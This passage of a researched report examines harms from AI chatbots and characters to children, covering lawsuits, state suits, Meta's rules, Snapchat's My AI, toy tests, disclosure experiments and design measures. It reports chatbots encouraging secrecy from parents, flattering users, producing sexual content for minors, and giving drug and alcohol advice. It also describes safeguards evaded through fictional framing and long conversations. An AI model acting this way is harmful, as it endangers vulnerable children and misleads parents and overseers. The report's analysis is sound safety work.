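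OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts to parents when it detects that a teenager may be in distress. In its tests of an updated model, 91% of responses to suicide-related conversations met its standards, up from 77%, and it reported more than 95% reliability in longer conversations, according to The Decoder. These figures suggest improvement, but they come from test conversations, and OpenAI chose both the tests and the standards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced a further update meant to detect risk that builds gradually.

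### The other families' lawsuits

The Raine case is now part of a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. California's courts combined them for the stages before trial because they raise common questions about GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. On 1 December, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits.

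Only two of the eight early ChatGPT lawsuits that lawyers described when they asked for the cases to be coordinated involved minors, aged 16 and 17, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The others who had died were 23, 26 and 48.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a product, the families can argue that its design was defective, under stricter rules than those for services. They point to design choices that, in their view, put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

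In one of the newest cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. He too had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and made dark remarks about life and death. They say it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he wrote about suicide. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count does not establish whether Mathias or the chatbot kept returning to the subject.

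If the family's account is right, OpenAI's earlier changes did not protect Mathias. He died seven months after parental controls became available and about three weeks before the update on risk that builds gradually. His father said the family had not been worried about ChatGPT. Parents who think their child uses it only for homework have little reason to set up controls meant for children who confide in it.

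### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deception. The states accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They also accuse it of building dependency through sycophancy and imitated emotion, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

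The allegation most relevant to a child's friendships is Arizona's, that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the chatbot of pretending to be a "fake friend".

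The eight states share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are not eight independent investigations. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The allegations may still be true, but a claim that appears in all eight complaints has no more evidence behind it than a claim in one.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is for users aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that it has protections for teenagers. It said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Neither figure refutes the states' case. The average can be low even if a few teenagers talk to ChatGPT for hours, and a teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it, as Adam Raine did.

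The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to impose penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving AI models, a demand that has little to do with children. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims. British Columbia sued in September. The eight states' cases are less than two months old, and their allegations remain unproven.

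### Meta's rules for chats with minors

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal guidelines for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could say. The guidelines allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations but prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was real, said the passages allowing such conversations were mistakes that conflicted with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

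Unlike a transcript, this evidence records what people at a company had approved. It can't show how often the chatbots behaved that way. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the Journal's tests manufactured and unrepresentative.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation after the Reuters report, and Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm or have inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls, though they could still use its general assistant. Meta's $18 billion settlement with American states in August 2026 ended a separate dispute about social media addiction on Facebook and Instagram.

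### My AI in Snapchat

Teenagers use Snapchat mainly to message friends. In April 2023 its owner, Snap, gave all users a chatbot called My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology and sat at the top of their list of chats. At first only paying subscribers could remove it. Users could bring it into a group conversation by writing its name. Unlike a companion app, which a child had to look for, My AI appeared among her friends without her asking.

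Adults had already tested My AI while it was open only to subscribers. A *Washington Post* columnist told it that he was 15 and planning a party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. A tester from the Center for Humane Technology posed as a 13-year-old girl who was going away with a 31-year-old man, and it offered tips for making her first sexual experience special. In both tests, My AI failed to recognise danger even though the user had stated an age. Snap responded by making the chatbot consider the user's registered birth date and by telling parents whether their children were using it.

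Britain's data protection regulator issued Snap a preliminary notice in October 2023 because the company might not have properly assessed the privacy risks its My AI chatbot posed to children aged 13 to 17. It closed the case in May 2024 after Snap produced a more thorough assessment. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint to the Justice Department alleging that My AI posed risks to young users, but did not publish the details.

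### A teddy bear and a Sith lord

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of AI toys marketed for children aged 3 to 12. The most worrying results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. Kumma told the testers where to find dangerous household objects and discussed sexual practices in detail. The testers had brought up sex first, but the bear introduced new sexual topics. Its safeguards weakened over conversations that lasted between ten minutes and an hour. Some of the toys also acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave.

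OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy withdrew its toys for a safety review, then began selling them again within weeks. The testers were adults looking for failures, so the results don't show that any child had such a conversation. But a 4-year-old can easily talk to a teddy bear for an hour, and the bear should not have discussed sex however the conversation started.

The Darth Vader character in Fortnite failed in a milder way. Epic Games released it in May 2025, using a language model and a synthetic version of the actor James Earl Jones's voice, with his estate's permission. Within hours, players who had worked hard to provoke the character had posted clips of it swearing and repeating a slur. Epic said it fixed the problem within 30 minutes, and no reports linked the character to serious harm. Epic could correct the character for everyone at once, which a parent can't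 do with another child who swears in the game.

### Why the safeguards failed

| Cause | Where it appeared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play overrode safeguards | Sewell Setzer's chats | Published messages |
| Safeguards weakened in long conversations | ChatGPT, Kumma | OpenAI's own statement, a consumer group's test |
| Encouragement of secrecy | ChatGPT | Allegations by Arizona and the Raine family |
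| Sexual content | Character.AI, Meta, My AI, Kumma | Allegations, internal rules, tests |
| No route to an adult | Character.AI, ChatGPT | Published messages, later changes by the companies |

A language model given a persona is instructed to stay in character, but a safeguard may require it to break character and talk plainly about a real danger. In Sewell's case, the chatbot stayed in character. Users can also start the role-play. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company says Adam got round ChatGPT's safeguards by pretending that his requests were about a fictional character. If so, the fictional framing weakened the safeguards, even though a 16-year-old who keeps returning to the same story may be writing about himself. A developer can't solve this just by banning sad stories, because teenagers also write them for school.

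The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is especially troubling for characters that act as friends, because a lonely child who talks all evening gets less protection than a child who asks one question about fractions. Companies that test mainly short exchanges will therefore overestimate how well they protect the children most attached to a character.

The evidence that characters encourage secrecy is weaker because the clearest claims come from plaintiffs in lawsuits. But some of the 10- to 17-year-olds in the Australian survey said a program had suggested that it alone understood them. This can happen without the company intending it. If a child tells a sycophantic chatbot "my parents wouldn't understand," it may agree, which gives the child one more reason not to tell them.

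Kumma produced sexual content after its safeguards failed during a conversation, but Meta's written rules permitted romantic talk with children from the start. Even a filter that enforced Meta's rules perfectly would have allowed those conversations.

The other failures were more dangerous because ChatGPT had no way to reach an adult. A friend who is frightened for a classmate can tell a teacher. In August 2025, ChatGPT could recommend a helpline but could not alert a parent, and OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. If Adam did tell ChatGPT that people had ignored him, advice to talk to someone he trusted was unlikely to be enough. Alerts can also do harm, since some teenagers will stop confiding if they expect a parent to be told, and a few are in danger from a parent. In September 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of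 their privacy and freedom, The Public's Radio reported.

Players deliberately got Vader to repeat swear words that its filter should have blocked, and the joke depended on an audience. The incident therefore fits none of these causes well.

### Children alone and children together

Sewell, Adam and Mathias each talked to a chatbot alone. The state suits also concern individual users, and Meta's rules covered conversations between a chatbot and one child. My AI could join group chats, but the published tests of it were one-to-one. The toy tests involved no children. Only the Vader character was built for a team, and the reports about it concern bad language rather than its effect on relations between players.

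The known incidents therefore provide very little evidence about the harm an AI character can do inside a group of children. Having other children present might make the character safer, because one of them could object or fetch an adult, much as Casey corrected the doll that told him to open the box. They might also dare each other to make the character say worse things, as Fortnite players did. And if a character mocked one child in a class chat, the harm might look like ordinary bullying, and newspapers would rarely report it as an AI incident.

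The deaths followed private conversations, but that doesn't prove that being alone with a chatbot caused them. Children probably use chatbots mostly in private, and someone who is already thinking about suicide may avoid discussing it in front of friends.

### What the cases can't show about frequency

Dividing the 33 lawsuits by the number of ChatGPT users, which OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put at more than 900 million a week, does not give the risk of harm. The suits include adults and more than one kind of harm. They also leave out families who never saw the chats, could not find a lawyer or did not want publicity. The Habib family went three months without information from the Lebanese investigation of Mathias's devices. The count could also overstate the harm, because when most teenagers use chatbots, some who die by suicide will have used one even if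 it played no part.

The rising number of suits is also a poor measure. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 product liability suits against AI companies in early November 2025, seven of them filed on a single day. Lawyers file cases together when they are ready, so a sudden increase can reflect their timetable.

Tests by journalists and consumer groups have a different bias. The testers choose risky questions, may keep trying until something goes wrong, and publish the worst answers. One such answer proves that the failure was possible, which is enough to justify fixing the toy, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary 7-year-old would encounter the failure, if ever.

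Companies can count more failures, but they also decide what qualifies as one. In 2023 Snap said that 0.01% of My AI's responses broke its rules. In 2025 Meta said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days. At Snap's rate, a teenager who received 50 responses a day would get one that broke the rules about every 200 days on average. These responses are probably concentrated among users who raise dangerous subjects, so a few teenagers may get many of them and most may get none.

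Surveys of children, such as the Australian one, give a better idea of how common the milder problems are, but they can't measure how often a chatbot contributes to a death. To estimate that, researchers would need the companies' records for users under 18, including how many had talked about suicide and how the chatbot replied. They would also need to find out what happened to those children afterwards and compare them with similar children who had not confided in a chatbot.

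## What telling children that a character is an AI does

Deaths linked to Character.AI and ChatGPT prompted rules in New York, California and elsewhere requiring chatbots to regularly remind users they are not human, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. A reminder can help a child only if she didn't know this or had stopped thinking about it, and if knowing it changes what she feels or does. Experiments with children give some support for explaining what a character lacks, and much less for simply labelling it an AI.

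### Four things a child can be told

| Disclosure | Example for a talking toy | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "This is an AI, not a person." | Whether the child mistakes it for a person |
| Capacity | "It doesn't get sad when you leave." | Whether she thinks it cares or can be hurt |
| Purpose | "A company runs it and wants you to keep using it." | How she takes its advice and its requests |
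| Recording | "The company keeps what you say to it." | What she tells it |

One notice can combine several of these. New York's, for example, covers identity and capacity.

Labelling a chatbot as an AI changes little when people can already tell that it is one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw no notice, and another saw an AI label before and during the chat. A third group saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

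On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and the instructions. People had noticed the label, since 98% of those who saw it alone remembered it. But at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

A label matters more when people would otherwise mistake the AI for a human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert and colleagues had 492 people get to know a partner by text, with replies written by either a person or a language model. In personal conversations, people who thought the AI was human felt closer to it than other participants felt to human partners. Labeling it as an AI reduced the closeness but did not remove it.

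Children are most likely to be fooled in text chats and online games, where they can't see who is writing. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students tried to identify language-model agents in a live group. One student spotted the agents because they used the word "fam", which the student hadn't heard anyone say in about three years. But developers can fix faults like dated slang, and children in an ordinary game aren't looking for impostors as these students were. A character that could pass for another player therefore needs a label saying it is an AI, even if a plush toy gains little from one.

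Purpose disclosure did best in the political experiment, but the result may not carry over to children. Reading that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its aims would make most adults suspicious. A plain statement that a company runs a toy is a much weaker warning, and a 6-year-old may not see why a company would want her to keep talking. Researchers don't seem to have tested purpose or recording disclosure for AI characters with children.

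### An adult explains what the robot lacks

The most detailed evidence on capacity disclosure comes from an Amsterdam study, *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020). In it, 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which asked for the child's name and favourite colour, played a guessing game about sports, told a story and danced.

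A researcher sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she explained something the robot, Nao, lacked. After it asked about favourite colours, she said that robots don't have favourite things. Later she said that Nao didn't care if it lost a game and couldn't imagine what children were thinking. To demonstrate its limits, she had the child answer "pizza" to a question about fries and pancakes, and Nao couldn't respond properly. She also turned it to face the wrong way, and it carried on as if nothing had happened.

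The other half heard remarks of about the same length on subjects such as football and fairy tales. The robot said the same things to every child. Afterwards, another researcher asked the children to rate the robot on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | With explanations | Without | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike (questions close to the explanations) | 1.60 | 3.53 | 69% |
| Humanlike (other questions) | 2.22 | 3.53 | 54% |
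| Alive | 1.79 | 2.95 | 32% |
| Similar to the child | 1.89 | 2.74 | 26% |
| Trustworthy | 3.89 | 4.33 | 8% |
| Like having another person there | 3.46 | 3.78 | 3% |
| Close to the child | 3.75 | 3.89 | 1% |

The last column gives the effect size, partial eta squared, which here is the share of all the variation in the children's ratings that is associated with whether they heard the explanations. Every difference except the one for closeness was statistically significant.

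The explanations clearly made the robot seem less human, although part of the 69% figure may come from children repeating what they had just heard. Their general impression changed less. On a nine-point line from human (1) to machine (9), children who had heard the 14 explanations placed Nao at 6.0 on average, while the others placed it at 5.0, the midpoint.

Trust here means believing that the robot is kind and honest, not that its facts are right. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that some children may have felt the robot had been hiding from them what the researcher explained. Trust also varied much more among children who heard the explanations (a standard deviation of 0.94) than among those who didn't (0.53). The explanations probably lowered some children's trust a lot and barely affected others.

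The researchers conclude that feelings of friendship don't depend on how human a robot seems. They point out that children of this age also feel close to animals, television characters and imaginary companions. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Closeness fell by 0.14 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a drop of about 0.38, nearly as large as the drop in trust (0.44).

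Earlier experiments mainly explained how robots work, and had even less effect. According to van Straten and colleagues' review, children still felt companionship with a robot after researchers described its technology and let them control it. Others credited a robot with feelings and free will after watching someone program it. In another experiment, children thought a robot could think and feel just as much whether the researcher called it a machine or a friend.

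Van Straten and colleagues' explanation is that these studies gave children information that didn't address their beliefs about robots' feelings. A child who believes that people can build a robot with feelings can learn about its motors and still believe it has feelings. Differences in method may also have played a part, since some of the earlier studies used group discussions or yes-or-no questions, which can miss a modest change.

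### The robot describes its own limits

In 2020, the Amsterdam researchers chose not to have the robot explain itself because they thought children would find an adult more credible. They also worried that a robot discussing its own limits would seem to have self-awareness, one of the abilities it was supposed to lack.

In *Transparent robots* (2023), a later experiment from the same research school, 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or did not mention this. The children who heard this felt less close to the robot and trusted it less.

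The researchers found that anthropomorphism mediated both drops. Mediation means that one thing affects another by way of a third. In this case, the robot's words made children see it as less human, and children who saw it as less human felt less close to it. If the disclosure changes anthropomorphism by *a* points, and each point of anthropomorphism goes with *b* points of closeness, the total change in closeness is

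a × b + c

where c is any effect that does not run through anthropomorphism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disclosure lowers anthropomorphism by 1.5 points and that each point is worth 0.2 points of closeness. Closeness then falls by 0.3 points through anthropomorphism alone.

The evidence is stronger for *a* than for *b*. The researchers varied the disclosure, so *a* is a causal effect, but they did not control how human each child found the robot, so *b* is only a correlation. Children may also see a robot as more human because they already feel close to it, as the sociologist Sherry Turkle has argued.

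The robot's perceived similarity to the child also mediated the drop in closeness, but not the drop in trust. This matters for characters that act as peers, because similarity is much of what makes another child a peer. A robot that asks about a child's favourite colour seems to have one too, and that apparent similarity is lost when the robot says it doesn't.

### Why closeness fell in one experiment and not the other

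The difference may depend on whether an adult or the robot gave the explanation. A child can listen to an adult's comments about Nao and still play along, because the robot stays in character. But if the robot itself says that it has no feelings, it drops the character the child was playing with. This would fit Clark and Fischer's view that people interact with a robot as a depiction, though neither experiment tested the same explanation from both an adult and a robot.

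Sample size may be enough to explain why the results differ, since an experiment with 276 children can detect a difference about 28% smaller than one with 144 can. The results may also be consistent with each other. In the 2020 study, anthropomorphism fell by between 1.3 and 1.9 points, depending on the questions. At the invented rate of 0.2 points of closeness per point of anthropomorphism, closeness should then have fallen by 0.26 to 0.39 points, and the 2020 data are compatible with nearly all of that range.

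Another experiment from Amsterdam gives a reason not to rely too much on what a robot says about itself. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a Nao robot that a person controlled either openly or in secret, and that either did or did not describe itself. The self-description made the robot seem less similar to the child, and knowing about the operator made it seem less independent and less human. Neither changed how close the children felt to the robot or how much they trusted it.

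Telling people that there is a person behind a machine can make it seem more human rather than less. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* describes an experiment in which people found a robot more humanlike when they were told that someone was controlling it, perhaps because they were describing the operator instead of the robot. A child who hears that people at a company run her toy might likewise imagine that a person is listening to her.

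Caroline van Straten's doctoral thesis, *The next best friend?* (2021), concluded that disclosure partly changes how children relate to a robot but does not prevent a relationship. She told the University of Amsterdam that children might therefore get the benefits of such relationships without adults deceiving them about what robots can do. The 2023 result means that disclosure may make children feel somewhat less close to a robot. That is a disadvantage for a robot that keeps a child company in hospital, but it may be an advantage for a companion app that a 12-year-old uses every night.

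### Why the robot's script would not work for a language model

The robots in these experiments recited prepared lines to one child at a time. In 2020, the researcher told children that robots can't think up riddles and can say only what is already in their computer. Much of what she said would be wrong about a character that runs on a language model, which can invent a riddle and has no trouble with the word "pizza". A 9-year-old could disprove such statements within a minute and might then doubt the true ones too.

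Statements about feelings are harder to disprove, but nobody can demonstrate them to a child either. It might be better to tell her things she can check or easily picture, for example that the character can't see who left her out at lunch and that the same program is talking to thousands of other children. In the 2020 script, the researcher similarly said that there were many identical Naos and that the child wouldn't notice if someone swapped them.

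The closest evidence with language models comes from Kim and colleagues. Children aged 11 to 15 felt less close to the chatbot that said it had no feelings, but they only read its messages, which were stiffly worded, and did not chat with it. Researchers do not seem to have told only some children what a language-model character lacks while they were talking to it, or to have followed the children for weeks afterwards.

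The amount of explanation also differs. The Dutch children heard 512 words of it in 12 minutes, with more than one interruption a minute. A single line in an app saying that a character is an AI can't be expected to have the same effect.

### What a 5-year-old makes of "I am an AI"

Most 5-year-olds can't read a notice, and many probably don't know what "AI" means. When an animated red panda says "I am an AI", a child may take this as the same kind of fact as its being a panda. Jayathilake and Ma found no evidence that children this young recognise such disclaimers. They describe a proposed set of stages in which the youngest users treat an AI as a social partner, older children understand what it is for, and adolescents can reason about how it works.

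A 5-year-old may also be too young for capacity disclosure, because children in Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's experiments responded to descriptions of a robot's mind only after about age 7. A younger child may repeat that a toy has no feelings and still treat it as before. The Amsterdam experiments included no children under 7, and van Straten and colleagues expected disclosure to work from about age 8, partly because children then get better at telling what is real in media from what is not.

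Younger children can still learn something if adults use familiar terms. Van Straten and colleagues cite a study in which preschoolers recognised a film scene as a dream when the film presented it as one. Showing children what an AI toy can't do may also work better than telling them. For example, a 5-year-old can watch a parent ask a toy what colour her socks are and hear it guess wrong, though this wouldn't work if the toy had a camera.

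### The argument against reminders

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that regularly reminding users they are talking to an AI may fail or do harm. The paper concerns chatbot users in general, and some of its premises hold up better than others for children.

There is good evidence that adults become attached to chatbots even though they know the chatbots aren't human. When the developer of a companion app called Soulmate shut it down, most of the users in a study that Borges and Gill cite described the loss as a death. Many older children also seem to become attached despite knowing, but this isn't necessarily true of 5-year-olds. Disclosure may still weaken attachment. In the 2023 experiment, hearing a robot describe what it lacked made 8- to 10-year-olds feel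 less close to it, at least straight after they had met it.

Another premise is that people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding then strengthens the attachment, so reminding them that it isn't human could increase the dependence the reminder is supposed to prevent. The children who practised with Lilo did feel safe from such judgement. But if users already know that a chatbot isn't human, it is unclear why hearing it again should make them confide more. It could do so only if they had stopped thinking about it, and then the reminder might also weaken the attachment. In two of the Amsterdam experiments disclosure lowered trust, which should make children less willing to confide, although nobody has measured what they then told the robot.

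Telling children that their messages are stored would address their reason for confiding more directly than telling them the character is an AI. In an interview, *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo notes that companion platforms don't have therapists' legal duty of confidentiality. A 13-year-old who thinks a chatbot can't turn her school against her might write less if she knew the company stored her messages. She might also stop asking for help she isn't getting anywhere else.

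Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders can hurt. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't human. A lonely person may feel worse when a pop-up reminds them that the chatbot isn't a person. This is a reasonable worry about a lonely 14-year-old, but nobody appears to have measured this effect in children. Twelve minutes with a new robot would be a poor test, because the child at risk is one who has relied on a character for months.

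Their most serious warning, based on the final message of one young person who died, is that a reminder might lead a vulnerable user to think of suicide as a way to join the character. Campos-Castillo adds that two teenagers who used chatbots had written a phrase from an online community about moving to other realities, but says it is unclear what role either the chatbots or the community played. None of this shows that a reminder ever prompted such thoughts. The wording may matter, since a child told that a character is "not human" could still believe it is a being that lives somewhere else. Saying that nobody is there would rule this out, but it may be the most painful version for a child with no one else.

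Other researchers want more disclosure to children. *Rethinking personhood and agency* favours making AI systems marketed to children state openly that they are artificial, because children may trust social machines too much and confuse a companion with a human friend. The two positions are compatible, because an app can explain at the start what a character is without interrupting a 14-year-old with a standard notice while she describes a very upsetting day. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be less harmful in less emotional conversations, and they call for research on when to pause them.

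### When to say it, and what the character says next

Existing experiments can't show the best time to make a disclosure. Researchers have explained robots to children before, during and after the children met them, and only the explanations given during the meeting had much effect. But those were also the explanations about capacities the robot lacked, so the difference could be due to timing, content or both.

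Reminding users at fixed intervals is a crude solution. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours, but OpenAI says the average teenager spends far less time than that on ChatGPT in a day. The reminders therefore reach mostly the heaviest users, who may well include the isolated people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

Jochen Peter, who led the Amsterdam project, suggests in CORDIS's *Future friends?* that a robot could tell a child it is a machine as part of their conversation. Children's own questions often give it a chance to do so. The 7- to 9-year-olds who tested their own AI toys for Xiao and colleagues most often asked about the toy's identity and what it knew, and some also tested its memory and its relationship with them. An honest answer to such a question doesn't interrupt the conversation and comes when the child is listening, but a child who never asks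 would not hear it.

Disclosure also does little if the character contradicts it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companion apps often expressed needs. One user's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved him, and another user said hers had gone from "more like a tool" to more like a person. A child who reads once that a character can't feel, but hears from it every evening that it missed her, gets far more evidence that it has feelings than that it doesn't.

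The 2020 experiment avoided this problem because the robot never claimed to have truly human capacities, and an adult was there to correct any wrong impression. Robovie, by contrast, claimed to be scared, which may be one reason so many children thought it had feelings. Researchers could test the conflict directly by giving a notice to some children but not others, and having the character claim feelings to half of each group.

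### Telling a whole group

Almost nothing is known about disclosure to several children at once. Van Straten and colleagues asked participants not to discuss the robot with each other, and excluded nine children who had taken a philosophy course on social robots a week earlier. At the end of the study, they explained to whole classes how the robot worked, but did not report the effect. In the earlier study where children watched someone program a robot, the researchers interviewed the children in groups and thought this might have influenced their answers.

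Other children could strengthen or undo the effect of a disclosure. If one 9-year-old announces that a toy is just a computer, the rest may agree, though some may not believe it. A child who has heard that the toy can't enjoy cake has a good reason to keep that to herself if her friends are throwing it a birthday party. Researchers would need to question each child alone to find out what she believes.

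A child who joins a group late may miss the disclosure. Suppose a class chat announces on Monday that one member is an AI, and a new girl joins on Thursday. The announcement is now far above the latest messages, if she can see it at all. She sees someone with a name and a picture who knows the class's jokes. She would see a label if it appeared beside the character's name on every message.

Such a label doesn't work for a voice. A boy who arrives halfway through a playdate hears a toy talking, but the notice may be in an app on another family's phone. The toy may be unable to detect that he has come in, so another child or a parent has to tell him it's an AI. He may feel tricked if he finds out later, though the girl who wanted to meet her virtual classmates in person was still eager to have them after she learned what they were.

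In a group, disclosures about a character's purpose and what it records also have to cover more than the company's role. When one child adds a character to a chat, the others need to know who added it, whether that child can give it instructions, and whether it was reading the chat before they joined. The adult friends who shared their chats with Liv had to work this out for themselves.

None of the disclosure experiments described here tested a group of children sharing an AI character, whether a scripted robot or a language model. A first experiment could have groups of four children play with such a character. Beforehand, an adult would tell some groups what the character lacks, the character itself would tell others, and the rest would not be told. A fifth child would join each group halfway through. The researchers could then ask each child privately what the character is, whether it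 would mind being left out and what the child would tell it.

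## Design measures that make an AI character fit for children

Besides telling children what a character is, developers can change what it says about its feelings, what it remembers, whether it speaks first, how readily it agrees, how a session ends and whom it can alert. Researchers have rarely tested how each of these settings on its own affects children, so most published guidance rests on expert judgement.

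Some of the most specific guidance comes from England, where the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards for AI tools in schools. In January 2026, the department added sections on emotional development, mental health and manipulation. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, writes that many of the additions reflect what pupils said in a consultation, and suspects that many school tools don't yet comply. The standards don't cover toys at home or companion apps, but they show what a strict set of rules would look like.

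### Persona and claims of feeling

The Department for Education wants developers to avoid names, avatars and characters that suggest personhood, as well as sentences that begin with "I think". It wants products to use phrases such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" instead. It makes an exception for role-play that serves a lesson, has a time limit and is clearly framed. A French class could order lunch from an AI waiter, but the waiter would have to disappear when the exercise ended. Sagi and Reut's quarrel would probably qualify for this exception, but virtual classmates who join every mathematics lesson probably would not.

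The rule is meant to stop children from becoming emotionally dependent on a program. The best evidence concerns claims of feeling. Children aged 11 to 15 rated a chatbot that claimed to care as emotionally closer than a plain one, and children aged 8 to 10 felt less close to a robot that described what it lacked. Nobody seems to have tested the separate effects of a name or the word "I". Radesky and colleagues also count the three dots that suggest a chatbot is typing as a humanlike feature. Developers could easily replace the dots with a progress bar, which also shows a child that an answer is coming.

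A plain system may teach less well than a friendly, expressive one. *Designing Child-Friendly AI Interfaces* (Kurian, 2025) reviews older research in which learners responded better to a friendly, expressive character even when the lesson was the same. It also cites a study in which consistent smiles and encouragement from robot tutors improved learning. A 5-year-old also needs language she can follow, and she wouldn't understand a term like "curriculum data".

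Kurian suggests selective anthropomorphism, in which a character has expressive eyes and quirks but occasionally reminds the child that it isn't alive. Her model is the film sidekick, such as Olaf the snowman in *Frozen*, who is helpful but often wrong. She based her advice, for ages 2 to 11, on about 70 hours of Disney animation and on theories of child development, and she leaves testing with children to later research. The films are good evidence of what young audiences can follow, but they offer little evidence of how talking to such a character every day for a month would affect a child, because Olaf can't reply.

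One of her sample lines also shows how easily a designer can overstep. The sidekick tells a child who hesitates, "I used to get stuck here too," but the program has no such past. "Lots of people get stuck here" would be true and just as reassuring.

### Memory

A character's memory of earlier conversations can strengthen a child's attachment to it. In *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (2022), Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks studied 46 children aged 8 to 10 over five sessions and found that children felt closer to a robot that used what it remembered about them than to one that did not. Memory also creates a privacy risk, because the character may tell a child's friends what she said in confidence.

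The Department for Education allows a product to remember what a pupil writes only if this directly supports learning or is necessary for monitoring. *Generative AI*, the rules for developers on the game platform Roblox, gives separate treatment to games that save the context of earlier conversations. It counts them as having "extended interactions", a category for chatbot-like features that can keep a conversation going.

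Removing all memory would have drawbacks. A tutor without memory has to identify a child's trouble with subtraction again in every session. More seriously, software that doesn't retain a child's remark about self-harm on Monday can't connect it with an ambiguous message on Thursday, like the last one Sewell Setzer sent.

A developer can separate these uses. The character could recall which sums a child found hard, while a separate safety system, which the character can't access, keeps a record of warning signs. The department's standards partly do this by restricting monitoring data to authorised staff. They also require software to watch for personal disclosures while storing as little as possible, and these aims conflict. Reports to teachers are supposed to show how personal a pupil's conversations are without directly revealing their content, but a teacher who sees only that a pupil's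 chats have become "more emotional" will struggle to know what to do.

### Who starts the conversation

*Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, 2025), an article for UNICEF's research office, lists "personality-driven proactivity" among three signals of how AI may change children's lives. A proactive character contacts the child first. For example, it might message her after school to ask how a test went. The message could comfort a girl whom nobody else asks, but it also brings her back to the app, and a company that earns money from her attention has a reason to send one every day.

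A character that speaks first is easier to defend within a lesson. Kurian suggests that a character offer a hint when a child hesitates for a long time. Repeated invitations in Peers4U drew 6- to 8-year-olds into discussions, but continued when one girl was angry. The Department for Education accepts prompts tied to the learning task, but not persistent questions without a teaching purpose or prompts that invite a child to share something personal.

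A reasonable default would let the character speak first once the child has opened the app, but would not let it message the child to start a session. This would probably reduce habitual use, though nobody seems to have tested it with children.

### Praise and disagreement

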